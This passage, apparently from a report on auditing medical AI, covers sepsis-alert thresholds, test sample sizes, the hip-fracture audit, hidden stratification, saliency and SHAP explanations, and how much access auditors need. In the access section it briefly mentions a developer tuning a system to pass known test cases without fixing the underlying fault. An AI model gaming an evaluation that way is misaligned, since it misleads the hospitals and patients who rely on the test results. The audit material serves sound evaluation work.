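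Once the probabilities are reliable, the hospital can work out the cut-off from the harm of each kind of error. Let F be the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a missed case. An alert is worthwhile when the patient's risk is above F / (F + M). If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20%. The ratio is a judgement about patients and staff time, so clinicians should set it. Kamran and colleagues report that the hospital's operations committee at Michigan chose a cut-off of 6 for the original model, from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

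The same ratio can show whether a system is worth having. In the example with 2% prevalence, the system caught 18 cases and raised 98 false alarms. If 19 false alarms do as much harm as one missed case, the 98 false alarms cancel out about five of the catches, leaving a net gain of about 13. If four false alarms do as much harm as one missed case, they cancel out more than 24 catches, which is more than the system made, and the hospital would be better off without it. Statisticians call the result net benefit, and a graph of it across a range of ratios is a decision curve. Dutta and colleagues found that the sepsis model had a net benefit only at low cut-offs, which make sense only if false alarms do little harm. At the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the alerts were right.

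These calculations compare the system with doing nothing, but hospitals already have doctors and nurses who look for sepsis. A fairer test is whether the system catches cases that staff would have missed or found later. Wong and colleagues found that, depending on the site, the second version's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC didn't fall when they discarded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they discarded scores from after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

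An earlier warning helps only if it leads to better treatment. Dutta and colleagues know of just one study that suggests Epic's model has saved lives. In it, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts. But the researchers identified patients by billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may record a larger number of mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

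### How many cases a test needs

Measuring how well a system detects a rare condition requires a very large test sample. The 1,000 patients in the example with 2% prevalence include only 20 true cases. If the system catches 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 68% and 99%.

A system that misses no cases in a test may still miss some in use. If its real miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n true cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no misses can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. After 30 true cases without a miss, the rate could still be as high as 10%. It takes about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%, and at 2% prevalence a hospital would have to test some 15,000 patients to find that many. If the system misses one case, the tester needs about 475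 true cases to show the same thing.

A hospital can save time by testing the system on 300 known cases from its records plus a sample of other patients. This works for sensitivity and specificity, but sick patients are overrepresented, so the share of alerts that are correct will look far too high until the tester recalculates it for the real prevalence. The known cases also exclude undiagnosed ones, which may be the hardest to detect. Finding groups of patients with unusually high error rates takes still more cases, because each group needs enough of its own.

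### How many hospitals test locally

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they test them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used such models within their health records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had done so for bias, up from 44%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* confirms that the survey asked about tests on the hospital's own data.

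These numbers probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of the hospitals replied, usually through the head of information technology, and the published results don't show how thorough the tests were or whether any model failed. A comparison of 50 patients and a six-month silent trial could both count as testing. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), a newer survey, found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, including tools outside the health record, but it didn't cover testing.

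### Should repeated local tests replace external validation?

Some researchers argue that even a good external validation tells a hospital too little, and that each hospital should test a system itself and repeat the test periodically. The sepsis studies support this view. The original model's AUC varied so widely among hospitals in one network that a result from one would have misled some of the others. The second version strengthens the argument because each hospital that retrains it ends up with a different model. A study in Oregon therefore provides evidence about the method, but only indirect evidence about the model that a hospital in Ohio will run. Local test results also go out of date, as any audit's do, which is a reason to repeat the tests.

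But local tests can repeat the developer's mistakes, as with the health-cost algorithm. A hospital that had used Epic's definition of sepsis in its test might well have confirmed Epic's figures. Outside researchers found the problem, and their work was useful to hundreds of hospitals that had never run such a study. Repeated tests also become harder to interpret once staff respond to the alerts, which is one reason monitoring after launch needs its own methods.

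The biggest obstacle is having too few cases. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts trial had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, under the broadest definition. At that rate, one such hospital would need more than two and a half years to collect 300 cases, and by then the developer may have released another version. Small hospitals would do better to pool their cases with those of similar hospitals nearby, and to use their own smaller tests to look for gross failures such as missing inputs or far too many alerts. Larger hospitals have enough patients to run a full silent trial before launch and after each major change. Both small and large hospitals still need external studies, which can rule out a bad product before anyone spends months testing it.

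## How does an auditor find the kinds of case on which the system fails?

An accuracy test measures how often a system is wrong, but doesn't show whether the errors have anything in common. If a fracture detector makes ten mistakes in 400 X-rays, they may be scattered at random, or several may involve patients with the same bone disease. Once someone notices the second pattern, doctors could guard against it by reading those patients' X-rays without the system.

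Liu and colleagues designed the medical algorithmic audit to find the kinds of case on which a system fails. Its five steps are scoping, mapping, collecting documents and data, testing, and reflection. They come from the internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed, which checks a product against the company's own ethical principles. Raji and colleagues illustrated their audit with invented products, such as a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Liu and colleagues replaced company principles with patient safety and used a real system that detects hip fractures as their example.

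*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that detects hip fractures, and its audit. The researchers trained the model on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, then tested it on 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, all from emergency patients who were not in the training data. The model's AUC was 0.994. Five radiologists who read the same images scored 0.969, or 0.985 when the researchers counted uncertain answers as fractures. At the chosen cut-off, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, fewer of each than any doctor in the study. A buyer who saw only these figures would have had little reason to look further.

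### Scoping and mapping

In the scoping step, the auditors write down the system's intended use and impact. The hip system was meant to detect fractures at the top of the thigh bone, after which the hospital would admit the patient to the orthopaedic team and book any further scans. The intended impact was faster surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and better recovery. The developer defines the use, but clinicians are better placed to define the impact, because two hospitals may buy the same product for different reasons and so count different things as failures. Clinicians also name the outcomes that must never happen, just as surgeons name operating on the wrong limb.

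Mapping means tracing how a case passes through the system and the hospital, and listing what could go wrong at each point. In the hip system, other programs first removed images of hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the Adelaide images. If they missed one, the fracture model would receive a kind of image that was not in its training data.

The clinician works out who looks at the X-ray before and after the system processes it, which existing checks might catch an error, and what happens to the patient if none does. In emergency departments, doctors often start treatment before a radiologist has written a report. A missed fracture there could therefore do more harm than the same miss in a clinic where a radiologist reads every image before treatment starts.

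### Ranking the risks

An auditor can soon list more possible failures than there is time to test. Liu and colleagues rank them using failure modes and effects analysis, a method that engineers use for aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices. For each step of a process, a team writes down how it could fail and what would follow, then scores each failure. The combined score, called the risk priority number, can include severity, occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detection (how well existing checks would catch it before it did harm).

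The hip-fracture auditors scored each failure's severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 1 meant a minor failure with no injury and no need to intervene, and 4 meant a catastrophic one that could injure or kill a patient and destroy trust in the system. An occurrence of 1 meant the failure happened at most once in six months, and 4 meant several times a day. They left out detection because staff could not easily have spotted most of the failures, so nearly all would have received the same score.

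Liu and colleagues insist that the number does not measure safety and that auditors should not use it as a pass mark. If an auditor multiplies the two scores, as engineers commonly do, a failure that could kill someone but happens at most twice a year scores 4 × 1 = 4. A harmless glitch that happens several times a day scores 1 × 4 = 4, but no hospital would treat the two alike. The scores are also subjective, so another team might rank the same failures differently. And a list of low scores may only mean that nobody thought of the worst failure. Auditors can use the number to decide what to test first, and to compare one audit with the next if they keep the same scale.

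### Collecting documents and data

Next, the auditors gather the developer's documents, earlier evaluations, and a set of test cases with the correct answers and the system's outputs. They also need facts about each case that the model never uses, such as the type of scanner or the patient's ethnic group, to sort the errors later. Clinicians supply local cases and can judge whether the recorded answers are right. In Adelaide, the 400 test images came from a larger set in which surgical records confirmed 91% of the fractures.

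Auditors usually don't need the training images. Liu and colleagues give them low priority, because a deep-learning model can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly on new patients. A datasheet is enough to show which patients were scarce in that data. They also think black-box access gives an auditor most of the benefits of white-box access, as long as the developer lets the hospital submit its own cases.

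### Reading the errors

Testing begins with what Liu and colleagues call exploratory error analysis. Someone with clinical training compares every miss and false alarm with cases the system got right, and looks for anything the errors share.

The radiologist who reviewed the hip system's ten errors noticed more abnormal bones than expected. Some patients had Paget's disease, which enlarges and distorts bones, and others had a badly deformed femoral head, the ball of the hip joint. Nobody had labelled the images for either condition, so the team went back through all 400 and found six such hips. The system got three of them wrong, missing two fractures and raising the only false alarm in the test. Its error rate was 50% in this group, compared with 2.5% overall.

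The average hid this because the group was so small. If a group makes up a share *s* of all cases and the system errs on a share *e* of the group, the group's errors make up *s* × *e* of all cases. That product can't be larger than the overall error rate. With 2.5% errors overall and 50% in the group, *s* can be at most 2.5% / 50%, or 5%. The abnormal hips were well below this limit, at 1.5% of the test cases. If the system had got all six right, the overall error rate would have been 1.75% instead of 2.5%, a difference that could easily be put down to chance.

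In a second kind of error, the system missed a fracture in which the broken parts had moved far out of line, which a person would easily see. The researchers suspected that the displaced pieces happened to form a curve like an intact hip's, but they couldn't tell from one case.

Some groups on which a system does badly are larger. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewed the cases the model missed, noticed that many of the patients had no drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether the patient had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94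 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

Drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the model could do well by recognising the treatment. It did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and would benefit most from an alert. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supports this interpretation. On two datasets, models gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax when a drain was visible, for both men and women, with and without the condition. Although a data scientist could have counted the misses, it took a clinician to recognise that a drain meant someone had already made the diagnosis.

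### Testing subgroups

Auditors can also choose groups in advance and measure performance in each. Groups defined by age, sex or ward are easy to test because hospitals already record these details. Liu and colleagues describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that other researchers tested on ten sets of patients from different places. Its AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 and its specificity from 73% to 92%. At 73% specificity, the system would have wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the people who didn't need a referral.

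Other groups depend on the task, and a clinician has to define them and often label the cases by hand. Fractures, for example, might be grouped by the location of the break and how far the bone has moved. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends also grouping cases by technical factors, such as the make of scanner and image quality, and settling the list of groups before the test.

The hip-fracture team compared the model's performance across the sexes, four age bands and nine types of fracture, and saw no clearly abnormal behaviour. Its lowest AUC was 0.964, for subtle fractures, the only group in which the radiologists did better than the model. But the test contained just nine subtle fractures. The 2019 study had tested the same model on 643 fractures, including 38 subtle ones. The model caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, a statistically significant difference.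 Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and nearly a third of the misses. A doctor is also more likely to need help with a subtle fracture than with an obvious one.

A system can also score poorly on a group because the test data are labelled wrongly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained another model to sort X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for images showing degenerative joint disease. A radiologist checked the labels and found that only 60% of the images with that disease had been marked "abnormal". Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore have been correct answers, so an auditor should check the labels in a weak group before concluding that the system is at fault.

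### Altering the inputs

In the third kind of test, the auditor changes something in a case and sees whether the output changes. Liu and colleagues call this adversarial testing, a term from computer security, where testers imitate an attacker. In medicine, the changes are more likely to imitate problems that arise by chance, such as a blurred image or a patient lying at an angle.

Suppose an auditor takes 50 X-rays on which a detector correctly found a fracture, covers the letter that marks the left or right side, and submits them again. If the detector now misses 15 of the fractures, it was relying on something with no medical meaning. A few dozen images can reveal a large effect because the auditor compares each altered image with its original. Researchers have misled a COVID-19 detector by changing such markers.

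Raji and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations from the list of possible failures. The clinician identifies which alterations occur in practice and which should not change the diagnosis. If heavy blurring hides the fracture line, for example, the system's confidence should fall.

These tests show that a feature can change the output, but not how often it will do so on the wards. Editing an image may also leave traces that affect the result. An auditor who can't alter images convincingly can instead collect real examples of the difficult kind, such as every X-ray from a portable machine in the past year.

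### Acting on the results

In the reflection step, the auditors compare the results with the intended use and impact, and decide what to do about each failure. The options include retraining the model on more of the difficult cases, adding a human check, and restricting the system's use. Clinicians judge whether the remaining errors are tolerable and whether staff can carry out the proposed safeguard.

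Liu and colleagues recommend further monitoring of how the hip system performs on deformed hips, and suggest excluding such hips from its intended use if more cases confirm the problem. Excluding them works only if staff can recognise deformed hips before the system reads them. Liu and colleagues also worry about fairness, since patients excluded from a helpful system may get worse care.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also ran the hip system on 81 images from Stanford University's hospital in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the Adelaide cut-off the system missed 10 of 40 fractures. They judged it unusable there without a new cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity from 75% to 97% but reduced specificity from 100% to 88%.

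### What the tests can miss

The finding about abnormal bones rests on six hips. The system got three of them wrong, so its true error rate on such hips could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Coincidence seems unlikely, because six hips picked at random would include three or more of the ten errors less than once in 4,000 tries. But the radiologist defined the group after seeing the errors, so this calculation is weaker evidence than it looks. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that such an audit is meant to find possible failures, not to prove them. That is reasonable if someone then checks the finding on more cases. Abnormal hips occur in 1.5% of patients, so finding 60 of them would take about 4,000 hip X-rays.

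Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor compares 15 groups, the number in the hip study, and the system performs equally well in all of them. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one group will appear to differ is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, if the groups are independent. The auditor can just as easily miss a serious weakness, because it may not show up at all in a group of nine.

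Subgroup tests also need a recorded property to sort cases by. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clinical records omit many properties of the image itself, such as subtle differences in how a machine acquired it. A system could fail on every image with such a property while its results for each age group, sex and hospital looked normal.

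Software can help by grouping cases that the model represents internally in similar ways. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax model. Chest drains appeared in 84% of the cases in a group with few errors and 17% of those in a group with many, so a person who compared the two groups could have discovered the problem. But on the X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the method barely separated the kinds of case they were looking for. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which hospitals rarely have. According to the 2026 paper, developers also train networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so cases on which the model fails because of such a difference may not be grouped together.

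Reading through a system's errors requires no labels, but it depends on what the reader notices and which cases are in the test. A sample of 400 patients has a 96% chance of including nobody with a condition that affects one patient in 10,000. In the thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) concluded that labelling, subgroup tests and audits were slow but the only reliable methods then available for finding such weaknesses. Oakden-Rayner also wrote that they can't replace clinical trials.

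### Audits since 2022

The hip-fracture team found no earlier audit of a medical AI system when it searched the literature in December 2021. Researchers have since written much about how to do such audits. Of the 58 publications that Davis and colleagues reviewed, about a third concerned health care, more than any other field. But nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or outlined a method instead of applying an existing one. Their search ended in November 2024, and hospitals may also carry out audits that they never publish. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* also says that auditing has only recently become popular in health care.

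*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) applies subgroup testing to newer systems that take both images and text, including some adapted for medicine. On chest X-rays, their average accuracy concealed failures on particular diagnoses. The labels in one large public dataset came from written radiology reports and could be wrong, so the researchers repeated the main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

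The researchers also gave every demographic group the same mix of diagnoses and of positive and negative cases. Otherwise, if older people in a test had more of the difficult diagnoses, a system would look worse for older people even if it handled each diagnosis equally well at every age. A hospital can match the groups in its own test cases in the same way, although this leaves fewer cases in each group.

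## Can an auditor find out what the model bases its outputs on?

A system's errors can suggest what it relies on, as the pneumothorax model's errors suggested that it relied on chest drains. Explanation methods are more direct. Researchers apply them to a trained model to indicate which parts of an input influenced its output. These methods are better at confirming a suspicion than at revealing a problem nobody has thought of.

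### How the main methods work

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that had the most influence on the output. The simplest kind calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another common kind, Grad-CAM, measures influence in a late layer of the network and produces broader patches of colour. A heat map shows where the influential parts of the image are, but not which of their features mattered. If the colour covers a broken bone, the system may have used the fracture line or a splint in the same place.

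Feature attributions are the equivalent for systems that use a list of facts about a patient. They divide a prediction among those facts. The best-known method is SHAP. Suppose a model predicts the risk of dying within a month. The average risk is 10%, but the model predicts 50% for a man over 80 with low blood pressure. It would predict 20% from his age alone and 25% from his blood pressure alone.

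SHAP divides the 40-point difference among the facts by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each fact adds. If age comes first, it adds 10 points and blood pressure adds the other 30. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 15 points and age adds 25. Age therefore gets (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points, and blood pressure gets (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5. With 20 facts there are over a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the averages.

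These numbers show how much each fact raised the man's score above the average. Treating his blood pressure wouldn't necessarily cut his risk by 22.5 points, because the model learned correlations, not causes. The numbers also don't show that age and low blood pressure together add 15 points more than the sum of what each adds alone.

A counterfactual is an altered version of an input that shows what would have had to be different for the system to change its answer. For a loan application, it might be the same form with an income $5,000 higher. Images are harder to alter convincingly, so researchers train a second AI model to produce the altered versions.

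### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that AI could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such models had learned. COVID-19 X-rays were scarce, so the groups had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

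DeGrave and colleagues built their own models in the same way, using 408 positive images from scientific articles and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost just as much. The drop persisted when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it wasn't just due to infected patients with normal X-rays.

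Heat maps gave the researchers an idea of the cause. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's edges. The researchers also trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed how cloudy the lungs were, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image's edges.

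They then tested these suspicions by editing the X-rays. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, although the patient's position is medically irrelevant.

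Some shortcuts also work at a new hospital, so local validation can miss them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from both sets of sources. If more men than women test positive everywhere, a model can get some cases right at any hospital just by recognising men. Half of the performance had disappeared in Spain, and some of the rest could have come from shortcuts like this one. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19, and that developers should apply explanation methods before any clinical use.

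### Dermatologists and altered skin images

Heat maps are less useful for skin cancer, because features such as colour can overlap or spread across the whole image. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactuals to audit five systems that can distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes: two smartphone apps, two academic systems and one that imitated the winner of a competition. They described the audit in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which was published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

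For each system, the researchers trained generative models to redraw a photograph in two ways, so that the system called one version benign and the other malignant. They designed the training so that the models would change only features that affected the system's answer. They also compared the two altered versions with each other rather than with the original, so that they wouldn't mistake changes the models made to every image for features that affected the answer.

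Two dermatologists removed images with visible flaws. They then examined 960 pairs, based on 192 photographs for each of the five systems. At about 30 minutes per 20 pairs, this would have taken each of them about 24 hours. They worked independently and didn't know which version the system had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a list of options for the rest.

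The most common difference was the darkness of the mole or other lesion. Nearly all the systems treated darker ones as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. Several also used irregular pigment patterns and the number of colours, which are standard signs of melanoma. But two systems also tended to give more benign answers when the surrounding skin had prominent grooves. A pinker image made one system's answers more benign and another's more malignant.

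To check the finding about pinkness, the researchers digitally shifted the colours of 20,260 images and ran them through all five systems. The outputs changed in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested, so a change of lighting or camera settings could alter a diagnosis. They tested only colour this way because no reliable technique could change another feature, such as a pigment pattern, while leaving the rest of the image alone.

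The dermatologists often noticed that the skin around the lesion was darker in the malignant version. This was most common for the system trained only on images of light skin. The study does not show whether the systems were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting, because the generative model may change both together. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin accurately. Photographing the same patients under different lighting would help separate the two.

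It is also unclear whether using some of these features is a mistake. Brown spots on nearby skin can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. A system that uses the same signs as doctors also isn't necessarily the most accurate. One of the smartphone apps gave the answers that best matched the dermatologists' choices, but other systems made better predictions.

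### Do the explanations describe the model?

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks. In the first, a tester replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and sees whether the heat maps change. In the second, the tester trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels and compares its heat maps with the original model's. If a method gives similar maps for CT scans whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, the method can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

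Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the network, and looked like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. For some methods, the map's values changed but a bird in the photograph was still recognisable, so a person judging by eye might not have noticed that the network no longer worked. A hospital usually can't run these checks itself because they require changing the weights or retraining the model, but it can ask the developer for the results.

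Passing the checks shows only that a map depends on the model. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who didn't know about it. The researchers trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's initials to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They also planted shortcuts in models for knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and trained other models to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model used its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the model had put in other categories and required at least 85% of them to switch to the category that went with it.

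The researchers' heat maps highlighted the initials in images that had them. But an auditor who didn't suspect the initials might look only at images without them, and the maps for those images gave no clear sign that the model used the initials. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. The methods also wrongly highlighted the initials for models that didn't use them.

The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend models that identified dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who had not heard about possible shortcuts gave the defective models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with them. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Among people who knew what to look for, only those who used TCAV rejected the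 defective models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares different kinds of explanation method on unknown shortcuts and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. There is no agreed way to make such comparisons. One common test hides the parts of an image that a heat map highlights and measures how much the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applies this test to seven heat-map methods for breast MRI scans and finds that their ranking may depend on how the tester alters the image. It also notes that an accurate map may have no clinical use if the model relies on something other than the disease.

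In November 2026, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether heat maps can at least identify individual errors (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*). They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on 25,554 images from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. The Grad-CAM maps for both networks passed the test with random weights. But on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the most intense point of the map fell inside the outline only 58% of the time for one network and 38% for the other. Radiologists who marked the same findings hit the outline 89% of the time.

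Chapagai and colleagues then measured how much of each map's colour fell on the chest. At the original hospital, a correct alert had a more chest-centred map than a wrong one about half the time, no better than chance. The model's confidence was higher for the correct alert about 65% of the time. In Hanoi, 57% of one network's alerts were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50%. Adding the map scores to measures of confidence improved error detection negligibly at best.

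This measure is crude, since a map centred on the wrong part of a lung scores as well as one centred on the right part. It also doesn't test whether maps can reveal a general reliance on side markers, as they did for COVID-19. But the result is strong evidence against treating a sensible-looking map as a sign that the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues reasonably use heat maps to look for patterns among a system's errors, but consider them too weak to assess risk on their own. Whether explanations help doctors notice mistakes in daily work is a separate question, as is the value of the reasons language models give in words.

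### Looking inside medical models

Newer methods look for recognisable concepts in a model's internal calculations. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally each feature responds to one thing, such as a pacemaker. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, and obtained features easier to interpret than the model's original ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), another AI model names each feature from the images that activate it most strongly.

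Finding a concept inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. A chest X-ray model may hold information about a patient's sex that has no effect on its diagnosis. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, distinguish what a model represents from what it relies on. They used a sparse autoencoder to automatically identify irrelevant concepts in a chest X-ray model whose training data contained a misleading pattern. They then trained the model to rely less on those concepts, which raised its accuracy on its worst-performing group of cases to the highest level they could expect.

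*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses a similar method on language models that make predictions from medical records, to stop them from relying on quirks of the records. But finding information inside a model doesn't always make it possible to correct the model's mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compares four methods on a language model performing a safety-critical task. The model's internal activity distinguished the cases almost perfectly, but the methods could not use this to correct its errors.

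Claims about a model's inner workings also need checking, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines. In its example, researchers say they have found the parts of a model that recognise heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. An auditor examines how they altered the descriptions and measured the effect, and finds that their measure hid the true effect. The claim fails, so the study can't yet support clinical decisions. For now, the work on medical models is most useful to developers, who can inspect and retrain their own systems. To inspect a model, a hospital would need its weights or an outside expert who had them.

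### How much access does an auditor need?

Liu and colleagues think black-box access gives most of the benefit, and that view suits a hospital that wants to test a fracture detector on its own patients. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than that. Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe grey-box access, which reveals some internal information, and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's data and records.

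| Kind of access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor submits | Error rates on test cases, and whether a given change to an input alters the output |
| Grey-box | Limited internal information, such as the activity of some units | Depends on what the developer shares, but may include whether the model holds information about a patient's sex |
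| White-box | The weights and all internal calculations, with the ability to retrain | Which internal features affect the output, and which small changes to an input are most likely to cause an error |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, design records and the developer's own test results | Whether a fault comes from the data or from a design decision |

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that nobody can try every possible input. Black-box tests can show that a failure exists but can't rule out others, and the results depend on which inputs the auditor chose. A developer who knows the test cases could also adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an image would push the score furthest in the wrong direction, instead of guessing.

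Many of the paper's examples involve people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or hidden abilities in general-purpose models. These matter less for a fracture detector that nobody is attacking. But the paper's point about outside-the-box access applies to almost any product, because a hospital can't find out where the training data came from by testing the system.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the middle position that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box access lets the auditor observe the actual system's behaviour without relying on an interpretation of its internals. The paper leaves open which uses require more access.

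Developers often refuse to give auditors more access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests on the developer's servers without copying the model's weights, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors handle secret information under contracts and legal penalties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Courts face a similar dispute when defendants ask to see source code.

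The skin-cancer audit shows how the two main kinds of access can complement each other. The researchers needed the systems' weights to train the generative models that revealed the influence of pinkness. They could then test that influence with only black-box access, by changing the colours and comparing the outputs. A specialist laboratory with the weights could therefore look for suspicious features, and each hospital could check them on its own images.

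However, an auditor must first obtain the weights. The developers of several other well-known skin systems declined to share theirs, so the researchers left those systems out. They obtained the two smartphone apps' models by unpacking the app files, which anyone can download. A hospital that uses a product over the internet has no such file to unpack and would have to negotiate access with the developer.

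## Is proven reliability enough if nobody understands the system?

A hospital that can't inspect a model's weights may still be able to show that the model works. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether that is enough. They differ over what gives a doctor good reason to believe an output, what else the doctor needs before acting on it, and what the patient is entitled to be told.

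### The case for tested accuracy

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended relying on tested accuracy by pointing to how little medicine understands about its own treatments. People tend to trust experts who can explain their advice, as an engineer can explain why a bridge will hold, but doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies a patient's mood. London argues that where theory is so incomplete, doctors should rely on what careful tests have shown to work.

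Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred the most extensive breast operations because they believed removing more tissue would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In a trial meant to prevent lung cancer, researchers gave high doses of beta carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of the disease. They stopped the trial early because more of these people developed lung cancer and died than in the control group.

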